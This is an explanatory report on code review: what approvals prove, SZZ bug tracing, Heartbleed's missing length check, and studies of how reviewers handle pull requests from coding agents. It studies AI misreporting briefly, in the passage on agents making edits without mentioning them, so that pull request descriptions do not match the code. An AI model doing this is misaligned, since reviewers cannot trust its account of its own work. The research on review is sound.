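A person looking for a weapon in an X-ray needs to recognise a shape, but a code reviewer often has to work out what a line does and compare that with what it should do. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which brain regions associated with language and mathematics became more active while people reviewed code. Visual search therefore explains at most part of the task. It fits best for faults people can recognise by their form, such as a missing `break`, and worst for those that require reasoning across files.

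In a laboratory search, a person makes hundreds of quick decisions in a session and can come to expect to find nothing. A programmer may instead review a few changes a day, each from an author they know. The same expectation could still build up over months, and trust in a particular author might have the same effect as rarity, but this is a guess.

Change blindness, the failure to see a difference between two views of a scene, does not easily explain why reviewers miss faulty lines, because a diff marks every altered line. In the classic experiments, Rensink and colleagues alternated two photographs that differed in one region, and viewers had to find the difference themselves. In the refund edit, the diff shows the old and new conditions one above the other, but the reviewer still has to realise that the difference matters.

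Diffs usually single out edited lines, but not in code that has moved. When an author moves a function to another file, a standard diff shows all of its lines as removed from one place and added in another. If the author also changed `<=` to `<`, that line is marked the same way as the dozens that only moved, and its two versions may be hundreds of lines apart. The reviewer has to find the difference from memory or by going back and forth, much like viewers trying to spot a change between alternating photographs.

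## What does a recorded approval prove?

A recorded approval proves that someone using the reviewer's account accepted the change. It doesn't prove that the person noticed every edit, and projects regularly find defects in code that reviewers have approved. For *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues studied six releases of two open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack. Between 18% and 40% of the modules in which every change had been reviewed still had defects after release.

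### What review tools store

Gerrit, a review tool that both systems use, stores each version of a change, the comments on it and the reviewers' scores. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) explains that a positive score means the reviewer agrees with the change, and its size, 1 or 2, shows how confident the reviewer is. Gerrit displays a score of 2 as "Looks good to me, approved". A separate score records that a person or an automatic system has tested the change. Once the scores satisfy the team's rules, Gerrit can merge the change automatically.

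Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recorded approvals in its bug tracker, Bugzilla. The reviewer set a flag on the proposed change, and Bugzilla stored the flag with the time and the reviewer's email address. According to *Investigating Code Review Quality*, by Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, Mozilla advised reviewers to approve a change if they believed it did no harm and had suitable tests. A reviewer can believe this after checking every line, or because the author is a trusted colleague.

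| Stored item | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approver and score | Someone using this account accepted the change | Which lines the person read |
| Times of upload and approval | The longest the review can have taken | How much of that time the person spent reading |
| Comments | The reviewer had something to say about these lines | Whether the reviewer read the others |
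| Files marked as viewed | The reviewer ticked a box for each file | Whether the reviewer read the file |

Reviewers don't record how long they spend reading, so McIntosh and colleagues had to use the time between upload and approval instead. They called a review hasty if the approval came before someone reading 200 lines an hour could have finished. A 400-line change approved after 90 minutes would count as hasty, but the same change approved the next morning would not, even if the reviewer spent only thirty seconds on it.

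Sometimes a change's author is the only person who gives it final approval. *Studying Reviewer Selection and Involvement in Modern Code Review Processes* (Thongtanunam, 2016) describes a Qt change that had received the lower positive score from one reviewer. After nine days without further comments, the change's author presumed it was fine and approved it.

### Tracing a bug fix back to an approval

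To estimate how often reviewers approve faulty changes, researchers can start from later bug fixes and work backwards. A common method is the SZZ algorithm, named after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. If a programmer at the online shop repaired the refund rule, it would work like this:

1. Find the commit that fixed the bug, usually from a bug number in its message. Here, the fix replaces `if age < 30:` with `if age <= 30:`.
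2. List the old lines that the fix removed or replaced, ignoring lines that it only added. Here, the list contains only `if age < 30:`.
3. Look up the last commit that changed each of those lines. Git's `blame` command does this, and here it leads to the change described as "Add delivery date to order email".
4. Discard any commit made after someone reported the bug, because it can't have caused it.
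5. Count the remaining commits as bug-inducing, and look up who approved them.

SZZ follows individual lines, so it is more precise than the method of Rahman and colleagues, who attributed a bug to the previous pull request that changed the same file.

Kononenko and colleagues applied the SZZ algorithm to changes that Mozilla made in 2013, excluding the largest 5%. The median change was 34 lines before this exclusion. Of 28,127 approving reviews, 15,188 (54%) were of changes that SZZ classified as bug-inducing. In Mozilla's three largest modules, the share was 54% to 56%.

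Reviewers did not necessarily overlook a visible bug in more than half of the changes, because some of the code may have been correct when they reviewed it. Bugzilla also contains requests for new features and documentation, and the researchers could not separate these from bug reports, so they treated every change as a bug fix. If the shop extended its refund period to sixty days next year, a programmer would replace the line containing `30`, and SZZ would identify the change that added that line as the source of a bug, although the line was correct at the time. Such cases could be common, because 80% of the commits the researchers collected had a Bugzilla number.

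The researchers checked the results for 100 commits by hand and judged 39 of 429 candidates (9%) to be false positives. All 39 involved only formatting, comments or blank lines. The check is therefore weak evidence of how many of the other 390 caused a bug.

SZZ also misses bugs. If a fix only adds lines, there is no old line to trace. If someone has reformatted a faulty line since it was written, `blame` leads to the reformatting instead. The Mozilla study could also count only bugs fixed by the middle of 2014.

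The 54% is hard to interpret because it has errors in both directions. An earlier study found 42% for Mozilla and 11% for Eclipse, a programming tool, and Kononenko and colleagues cite a range of 10% to 74% across projects. These figures all leave out the bugs that reviewers caught before approving the change, so they are not miss rates like those from experiments with planted defects.

The same study also looked for features of a review that were associated with later bugs. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, their model implies that doubling the number of changed lines made a change about seven percentage points more likely to count as bug-inducing. This fits Baum and colleagues' finding that reviewers miss more in larger changes, but supports it only weakly, because a larger change contains more lines that a later fix might replace. SZZ would therefore flag it more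 often even if reviewers read it just as well.

Reviewers who had completed more reviews approved slightly fewer bug-inducing changes, and those with more pending requests approved slightly more. Changes that more people discussed were less likely to count as bug-inducing. But comments from the reviewer were associated with slightly more bugs, perhaps because difficult changes attract comments. The researchers split these factors between two models that both included size, and neither explained more than about 17% of the variation.

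### Does code have fewer defects when every change is reviewed?

McIntosh and colleagues compared parts of a system that differed in how many of their changes had gone through review. They studied two releases of Qt and one each of VTK and ITK, two open-source imaging toolkits. They treated each directory as a component and counted the defects that programmers fixed in the six months after release.

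Their published counts allow a simple comparison between components in which every change had a review and all other components.

| Release | Defects after release, every change reviewed | Defects after release, other components |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

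The fully reviewed components had significantly fewer defects only in Qt 5.1.0. In ITK, they had defects more often than the other components. Review probably didn't cause those defects, so the components must differ in some other way, and such a difference could also explain the result in Qt 5.1.0.

After adjusting for factors such as size and earlier defects, McIntosh and colleagues found that review coverage, the share of changes with a review, helped to explain defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK but not in the other two releases. They report that a typical Qt 5.0.0 component with less than 60% coverage is expected to have at least one defect. However, they rounded every predicted fraction of a defect up to one, so the 60% mark is only the point where the prediction rises above zero.

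Bavota and Russo found that unreviewed code was twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed code, according to *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review* by Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues. An approval can therefore be a reason to expect fewer defects without being evidence that a particular edit is sound.

### Quick and quiet approvals

The amount of activity in a review might be more informative than its mere existence. McIntosh and colleagues looked only at components with full review coverage and measured how many changes in those components had no discussion, a hasty review or approval from the author alone. In all three releases with enough data, components with more undiscussed changes had more defects. Hasty reviews were linked to defects only in Qt 5.1.0, and self-approval only in Qt 5.0.0.

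Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files*, made a similar comparison for individual files, using 11,736 reviews of changes to two versions of Qt to test whether files that later had defects had received lighter review. According to the detailed results in Thongtanunam's dissertation, reviews with more reviewers per changed line than the median had 20% to 26% lower odds of involving a file that later had a defect. The odds were 14% to 19% lower for reviews with longer discussions per line, and 16% to 42% higher for reviews that covered more lines per hour than the median.

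But these measures may partly reflect the size of the change. Two reviewers on a 20-line change is one reviewer per ten lines, but on a 200-line change it is one per hundred. The researchers also put a review in the defective group if any of its files later had a defect. A change to many files is more likely to include such a file, so the defective group probably contained larger changes. Reviewers could have been equally attentive in both groups and still appeared less involved in the defective one.

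The researchers also read a sample of 372 reviews to see what the authors revised. Most led to improvements in documentation or structure. Reviewers seldom prompted a correction to the program's behaviour. Each kind of correction, such as changing a comparison, resulted from about 5% of reviews on average, even in files that later had defects.

At Sony Mobile, Shimagaki and colleagues found no link between defects and review coverage, discussion length or review time. One explanation from their interviews with staff was that much of the reviewing happened in person. A senior architect described regular meetings where programmers could discuss changes spanning several files in Japanese. An approval with no comments in Gerrit could follow an hour of discussion. The time stamps were also misleading, because reviewers dealt with urgent changes first. All 25 senior engineers who answered a follow-up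 survey agreed that priorities could make the measures of review time meaningless.

### What silence can mean

An approval without comments may mean that the reviewer read the change carefully and found nothing wrong. Most small changes probably deserve such an approval, and a reviewer who invents an objection to prove they were reading wastes the author's time.

A single approval without comment is weak evidence of how carefully the reviewer read the change. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of every 1,000 changes have a defect. A careful reviewer finds half of these and approves the other 975 changes without comment, including 25 faulty ones (2.6%). A reviewer who reads nothing approves all 1,000, including the 50 faulty ones (5%). The careful reviewer nearly halves the risk that an approved change is faulty, but at least 95% of either reviewer's approvals are for sound changes.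 To tell the reviewers apart by the bugs found later, a team would need roughly a thousand approvals from each, even if every bug came to light.

A defect that escapes review isn't always the reviewer's fault either. Some defects arise because code outside the diff behaves unexpectedly, or because someone changes that code later. Others were already in the code before the review. For example, a serial-port component of Qt was started before the project used Gerrit, so reviewers of later edits may never have seen much of its code. At Sony Mobile, about 30% of components came from outside suppliers. Reviewers checked for conflicts when merging supplier code, but often overlooked code that merged cleanly.

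Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many escaped defects a reviewer could have seen in the diff. Nearly all the bugs that Yang and colleagues checked by hand were detectable, but they came from a benchmark for testing reviewers, which is supposed to contain detectable bugs.

### The missing length check in Heartbleed

The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library that encrypts internet connections, was visible in the diff that introduced it. The diff added a feature called heartbeats, in which one computer sends a short message and the other sends it back to show that the connection still works. Robin Seggelmann, a doctoral student, wrote the feature, and Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's core developers, added it to the shared code in *Support for TLS/DTLS heartbeats* (Henson, 2011). The commit message contains the lines "Submitted by: Robin Seggelmann" and "Reviewed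 by: steve".

The change added more than 200 lines, including 151 in one of the two files with the flaw. These are the lines that matter from Henson's commit, with explanations added:

```c
n2s(p, payload);           // read the length that the sender states
...
memcpy(bp, pl, payload);   // copy that many bytes into the reply
```

The program never compared the stated length with the actual length of the message it received. A sender could supply one byte and claim to have sent 65,535. The reply would then include whatever came next in the computer's memory, which might be secret. In *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, the commit that fixed the bug, Henson (2014) credits Neel Mehta of Google with discovering it and confirms that it could reveal up to 64 kilobytes at a time.

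*Attack of the week* (2014) reproduces the repair, which includes this check:

```c
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)
    return 0;
```

The left side adds up the parts of a heartbeat message: one byte for its type, two for the stated length, the content and at least 16 bytes of filler. If the total is more than the program received, the program ignores the message.

A reviewer didn't need to open another file to find this fault, because the length of the received message, `s->s3->rrec.length`, appeared in the same function, a few lines above the copying. But the fault was a missing check, so no line looked wrong. It resembles the unchecked amount in the vacation software, which only 21% of reviewers reported. The new code also contained a length check in the function that sends heartbeats, where the content is always 18 bytes and can't be too long. That check might have reassured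 a reader that the author had dealt with lengths, though there is no evidence that it reassured Henson.

Inexperience is an unlikely explanation. Seggelmann had helped write the specification for heartbeats, and Henson knew OpenSSL well. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* describes this type of weakness as very well known and notes that many automatic tools routinely examined OpenSSL, so the tools missed the bug too.

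In an interview reprinted in Hot Air's *Man who introduced Heartbleed security flaw denies he inserted it deliberately* (2014), Seggelmann, who wrote the code, said that the reviewer, Henson, "apparently also didn't notice the missing validation". This is Seggelmann's inference rather than Henson's own account. The commit doesn't show whether Henson skipped those lines, read them without considering that a sender might be dishonest, or assumed another part of the program checked the length. An approval would also look the same if an author had deliberately hidden a harmful change.

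Henson committed the code just before 11 p.m. UTC on New Year's Eve, but the review could have taken place days earlier, so the time of the commit doesn't show that he was in a hurry.

SZZ could trace this bug only because of how the programmers wrote the fix. In one of the two files, they moved some existing lines below the new check, so the diff shows nine lines added and five removed. SZZ would probably follow the removed lines back to the 2011 commit. If the programmers had only inserted the missing check, SZZ would have had no removed lines to trace, and a study based on it would have counted the original review as a success.

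Henson and Seggelmann had an early chance to find the fault. In February 2012, before the first release with heartbeats, Seggelmann submitted a correction to the filler bytes in the same code, and Henson committed it as *Fix padding bugs in Heartbeat support* (Henson, 2012). The length check remained missing for two more years. The commit message has no "Reviewed by" line, but Henson may have reviewed the correction without recording it.

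## Do people review code from AI agents differently?

Reviewers say they trust code from AI agents less, and they look at code for longer when it is labeled as AI-written, but nobody seems to have shown that they find more of its defects. In the largest experiment on the question, with 385 developers, an AI label had no reliable effect on whether people accepted wrong code.

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and opens pull requests with little step-by-step direction. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub figures showing that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on the site in June 2026. If an agent had written the shop's refund edit, the diff would show the same two lines, but the reviewer might read them more suspiciously, or more hastily because so many other changes are waiting.

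### What reviewers say they do

For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. Each person answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and those generated mainly by AI. When asked how much they trusted the code to be correct before inspecting it, 64.9% rated the AI-generated requests lower.

| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
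|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Most often approves after reasoning through critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Usually blocks approval if doubts remain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stops to ask for more information if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The question about doubts described a part of a change that the reviewer did not have time to verify. The share who would block approval more than doubled, but 56% would still usually do something else, such as approve the change and document the doubt.

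Reasoning through critical cases would expose the refund edit, because a reviewer who tries days 29, 30 and 31 will see that day 30 now gives the wrong answer. Respondents also said that when the code came from AI, they relied less on test coverage and were more likely to rewrite part of the logic themselves to check it.

Respondents were describing their own behaviour, and people often describe themselves as more careful than they are, as Braz and Bacchelli's answers about security suggest. Asking about human and AI code side by side could also have prompted respondents to report a difference, although they could answer that they saw none.

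The sample may also lean towards people with strong opinions. The researchers collected about 3,900 email addresses and advertised on LinkedIn, and 261 people responded. However, 78% of the final sample had reviewed ten or more AI-authored pull requests, so most had relevant experience.

A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), also reports on 239 practitioners from 31 countries. It seems to use the same survey, so it can't count as independent confirmation. Respondents rated their acceptance of revisions that had passed automated tests. For all eight types of change, more respondents rated the AI version lower than higher. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39.

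The researchers call these gaps upper bounds. The wide gap for refactoring still makes sense, because tests may not cover everything that a refactoring should leave unchanged, and a small edit is hard to see among lines that have only moved. Respondents said their willingness to review AI-authored work depended on things like a limited scope, a clear reason for the change, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later.

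Reviewers can apply this caution only if they know or guess that AI wrote the code. People may submit generated code under their own names, and reviewers rarely know where each line came from, so Rahman and colleagues asked about perceived authorship.

### Where reviewers look

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* used eye tracking to test how reviewers treat code labelled as AI-written. The researchers recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations and gave each of them four Python files to review, averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code, which came from versions of two open-source projects from before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. Each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

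Participants fixated on labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. The researchers also measured saccades, the jumps the eye makes between fixations. Short jumps suggest detailed reading, and long ones suggest skimming. Saccades were about the same length with and without the label, so the researchers concluded that people spent more time on the labelled code but did not inspect it more thoroughly.

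Some of the extra time may be due to how the code was presented rather than its attribution to AI. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the whole passage. Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. Reviewers might also spend longer on a highlighted passage with its own specification if the label named a human colleague as the author, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

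The researchers planted faults in the files, such as wrong variables and function calls, to make the reviews realistic. They told participants their performance would not be assessed, and they did not measure how many faults people found, so we can't tell whether looking longer helped people find more. Baum and colleagues linked longer reviews to finding more faults, but Smith and colleagues found no such link for longer fixations.

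Participants' accounts of their reviews did not always match their eye movements. Twenty of the 32 said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other twelve said they used different criteria, for example by paying more attention to whether the logic was correct.

A label can also move attention away from the code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* describes an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when the researchers presented a patch as automated. This shift would help a reviewer notice a missing test for day 30, but a reviewer reassured by the existing tests would be more likely to miss the edit.

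### What reviewers catch

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers' decisions rather than their attention. On GitHub, someone can answer a review comment with a suggested revision to the code, which others can accept with a single action. Each of the 385 participants reviewed a change that included one suggested revision and decided whether to accept that revision. The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or to AI, and they accounted for whether the revision was correct.

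People accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. There was no statistically supported evidence that the label had an effect or changed the effect of complexity. The complexity result fits what Singh and colleagues had expected, which was that complex code would make reviewers rely more on quick judgements and on the suggestion they were shown.

Labels may still make a difference too small for this experiment to detect. If participants were split evenly between the two labels, each group had about 190 people. Assuming half of one group accepted the revision, a rough calculation suggests that an experiment of this size would usually detect a difference of about 14 percentage points but would probably miss a difference of 5 points. The comparison for wrong revisions alone would be even less sensitive, because only some participants saw one. However, the result makes it unlikely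 that an AI label has as large an effect as Braz and colleagues found for an instruction to look for security problems.

The task also differed from finding a small edit in a large diff. Participants knew which piece of code they had to judge, so the experiment tested whether they recognised a fault in it and rejected it. A label might have a larger or smaller effect on whether someone opens `refund.py` at all.

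Smaller experiments give mixed results. Rahman and colleagues summarise one by Huang and colleagues, in which 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when a label attributed them to a machine. The machine was an automated repair tool that predates today's language models. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues told some of 28 students that a language model had written the code they were working on. These students did more of some kinds of checking and performed better in some respects. But they were repairing the code as well as judging it, which gives people more reason to keep looking than simply approving it would.

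These experiments change only the label on the code. Real code from agents may also contain different mistakes from human code. According to LeadDev, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had project maintainers review AI patches without knowing their source. The patches had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, and the researchers mixed in human-written patches that were known to be good. The maintainers would have rejected between half and two thirds of the AI patches, depending on the model, and they approved only 68% of the human ones.

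Reviewers can treat AI-written code differently even when it isn't labeled, because the code itself is different. METR's rejection rate for AI patches doesn't measure how many defects reviewers found, since a maintainer can reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't follow the project's conventions. Reviewers also rejected about a third of the human patches, so the gap between the two rejection rates, roughly 18 to 35 percentage points, is more informative than the AI rate alone. That gap depends on which models METR tested, and newer ones may have narrowed it.

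Researchers could test whether reviewers catch more defects in code from agents by planting the same defect in the same long diff, telling half of the reviewers that a colleague wrote the code and the other half that an agent did, and comparing how many in each group find the defect. No published experiment seems to have done this.

### Pull requests with no recorded review

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 20,621 of the pull requests (61.38%).

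The other 12,975 had at least one recorded review. AI systems alone reviewed 7,625 of these (59%), people alone reviewed 1,316 (10%), and both reviewed 4,034 (31%). The paper's text misprints the last share as 40.34%, which looks like the count with a decimal point added. Its table gives the correct figure, 31.09%.

Duma and colleagues caution that maintainers may read a pull request without leaving a comment. They counted silent approvals as no review because they couldn't tell the two apart. The 61.38% is therefore the share without a visible review, and someone may have read some of those changes carefully. The figures also don't separate merged pull requests from rejected ones.

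The comparison with human-authored pull requests in the same projects does not support treating the 61.38% figure as evidence that people neglect code from agents in particular.

| | Agent pull requests, all projects | Agent pull requests, shared projects | Human pull requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
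| Reviewed only by people | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Reviewed by both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

In projects with both agent and human pull requests, the human ones were slightly more likely to have no recorded review. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent requests and 30.8% of the human ones. The overall figure of 61.38% is high because of the remaining projects, where 17,840 of 23,980 agent pull requests (74%) had no recorded review. These may include many projects in which one developer directs an agent and merges its work without a formal review. If so, the overall figure mostly reflects which projects use agents.

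In the shared projects, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Such an instruction is recorded as human participation, even if the person typed it after seeing an automatic error message and never read the code.

Excluding these instructions and commands to other automatic tools, people left about 43 comments for every 100 agent pull requests and 74 for every 100 human ones. These comments range from "thanks" and "lgtm" to detailed criticism. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or complexity of the changes, so human pull requests may have given people more to discuss.

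Other evidence is mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than when reviewing human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers paid closer attention or that the code needed more repairs. Rahman and colleagues also describe a study by Haider and Zimmermann of 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests. Reviewers often raised documentation, code style, structure, tests and security, similar to what Mäntylä and Lassenius found in reviews of human-written code.

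If an agent makes an edit without mentioning it, the pull request's description won't fully match the code. Gong and colleagues, whom Duma and colleagues cite, found that projects were less likely to accept agents' pull requests with mismatched descriptions, and took longer to merge the ones they accepted. Reviewers may have noticed some of the mismatches, but they might instead have objected to careless code that came with careless descriptions.

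Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of human ones, with similar review times. Most rejections were for reasons unrelated to flaws in the code, such as another developer having already made the change. Projects merged most pull requests of both kinds without revision.

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) reports that pull requests from OpenAI's agent Codex closed about ten times faster than human ones in the dataset that Duma and colleagues used. Li, Zhang and Hassan say this raises doubts about how deep the reviews were. The speed may reflect shallow reviews, but a developer who directs an agent can also read its work before opening the pull request, and GitHub's records would not include that time. The data date from 2025, when agents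 were less capable and fewer people used them.

### Longer queues after companies adopt AI

Even suspicious reviewers need time to check code carefully. The most detailed study of their workload is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. They used records of pull requests, tasks and meetings from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them.

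Published figures from this study conflict, largely because it has two versions. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* relays Ars Technica's report on the earlier version. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarises the version of 14 November 2026, which has newer data.

| After adopting coding agents | Earlier version (UA.News) | November version (Woodruff) |
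|---|---|---|
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49%, from submission to merging | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Completed tasks | No significant change | +13.7%, of borderline significance |

*AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) reports that the average time in the earlier version rose 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. The article's summary also uses the 49% figure for the number of comments, but its text gives 35%, so some of the conflict comes from the reporting.

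Woodruff took this study as evidence that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by reviewing it more carefully, having previously argued that they approve it without much thought. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once started. Chen and Stratton also estimate that firms moved people from writing code to reviewing it, with review labour rising by 43.4% and coding labour falling by 22.7%.

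By the same estimates, most of the extra 58.5% was probably spent waiting, for instance for an author's reply or for a reviewer with several other changes open. If it had all been spent reading, then with 35.7% more pull requests, total review labour would have more than doubled, but it rose by 43.4%. The amount of code rose by 44%, so review labour per line hardly changed. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it gives no sign that people read each line more carefully than before.

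There is better evidence that reviewers objected more. In the earlier version, the share of pull requests in which reviewers required changes nearly doubled, according to UA.News. Reviewers may have been more vigilant, or the code may have been worse. The rise in comments is harder to interpret, because AI systems wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% increase includes those comments, and AI systems wrote hardly any before, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4%.

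Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, which Woodruff takes as a sign that reviewers were maintaining their standards. That may be right, but automated tests and AI reviewers could also have caught the extra faults, and some bugs may not have surfaced yet. Woodruff adds that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the study has no data on outages.

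Firms can't easily clear the review queue by assigning more reviewers. People already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, whereas Chen and Stratton would expect 17.2% if reviewers were chosen at random.

Individual diffs may be growing much faster than these company averages imply. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with data on their use of AI tools. For agents that edit code while the developer works alongside them, IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that lines of code rose 741% and pull requests 65%. If all those lines went through pull requests, the average pull request became about five times as long. In Chen and Stratton's figures, lines per pull request rose by only about 6%. The gap may arise because Demirer, Musolff and Yang follow developers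 who take up a tool, while Chen and Stratton follow whole firms, where many people use it little. If the growth is anywhere near fivefold for heavy users, their reviewers face an increase in diff size like the one that halved detection in the experiment by Baum and colleagues.

Companies that sell software management tools have published more dramatic figures. LinearB, one such vendor, analysed 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations and found that those from agents waited more than five times as long for review as others, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. One explanation in the article is that an agent's change may have no clear owner to press for a review. That would help explain why the Codex pull requests on GitHub were fast, since many of them may have had a developer ready to merge them. GitLab surveyed 1,528 professionals,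 and IT Brew reports that 85% agreed that AI had shifted the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. The survey measured opinion, and GitLab has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells a platform for storing and reviewing code.

Faros AI, which sells developer analytics, used data on 22,000 developers to compare each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that the median time in review was 441.5% higher, or more than five times as long, in the period of highest use. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods, such as reorganisations or new review rules.

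Faros AI also reported a 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without any review. If this is an increase in their share of all merges, more code is bypassing review. If it is an increase in their number, it may only reflect growth in the total, because pull requests of all kinds rose by 35.7% in the November version of Chen and Stratton's study.

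## Do smaller diffs, checklists or more reviewers help?

Of these remedies, adding a second reviewer has the strongest evidence. In an experiment on a live project, two reviewers found more defects than one, but four did no better than two. Checklists, splitting mixed changes and reading the tests first have not reliably increased the share of production-code defects that reviewers find. In one small experiment, showing reviewers how risky a change is did increase that share.

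### Splitting a change that does two things

Researchers call a change tangled when it serves several, possibly unrelated, purposes. The shop's pull request is tangled because it adds a delivery date to emails and changes the refund rule. A reviewer has to work out which edits belong to which purpose before judging any of them.

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested whether it helps to split a change by purpose. Their 28 participants (12 professional developers and 16 graduate students) first got to know the code of a small arcade game by adding three features, then reviewed a change to it. The change covered about 100 lines in seven files and had three planted defects. It gave one of the enemies a new way to choose its moves, and it moved some code that all the enemies used into one place. Half of the participants received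 both parts in one pull request, and the other half received them in two.

The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect.

| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
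| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes | 0.66 |

Splitting changes into smaller diffs did not help people find more defects. But with only 14 people in each group, the results are consistent with anything from a gain of about 12 percentage points to a loss of about 26, so a small benefit remains possible.

The drop in false alarms is the paper's main positive result. One participant with the mixed change complained that a loop never used its variable, although the variable set the number of repetitions and a comment explained this. Screen recordings suggest that people with the mixed change more often judged an edit without looking at the code around it, and half of that group's false alarms arose this way. But there were only seven false alarms in total, too few to support a firm conclusion. The researchers also made six comparisons of defects, comments and times, which would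 give about a one in four chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 even if there were no real differences.

These results are consistent with the finding by Baum and colleagues that detection falls by about half in a much larger diff. They compared 31 lines with 490, whereas everyone in this experiment read the same 100 lines, and splitting changed only how those lines were grouped. Splitting a 490-line change might still help if the reviewer reads the parts on different days or if different people review them, but a reviewer who reads all the parts in one afternoon still has 490 lines to check.

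An earlier experiment by Tao and Kim was more favourable to splitting. Students performed review tasks better with untangled changes than with tangled ones, and in about the same time. Di Biase and colleagues describe the experiment as promising but preliminary.

Splitting a change into separate pull requests could draw attention to an otherwise unannounced edit by giving it its own title, though neither result measures this effect. A reviewer who opens a pull request called "Shorten refund period" knows what to check. This works only if the author knows about the edit and is willing to declare it, so it doesn't help with a `<` typed by accident or a change the author wants to hide.

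Splitting the changes did not measurably increase review time. The experiment did not measure how much work it takes an author to separate changes, because the researchers had done that beforehand. Participants used GitHub when and where they chose, which is closer to daily work than most experiments, but they were volunteers reviewing changes to a game that nobody depended on.

### Checklists and guided reading

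Studies of checklists disagree, according to Braz and colleagues' review of earlier work. In one, undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms. Another student experiment found no significant difference in efficiency, and two studies of people inspecting software requirements found no significant difference in the number of defects detected.

In a 2022 experiment on security, giving reviewers a checklist had no significant benefit over just telling them to look for vulnerabilities, even though both checklists tested had items relating to the two planted problems and the software warned anyone who left items unanswered. With the checklist tailored to the change, 28 of 41 people found the outdated MD5 method (68%; the paper's table misprints this as 61%), compared with 25 of 41 who had only the instruction (61%), a difference that could easily be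 chance.

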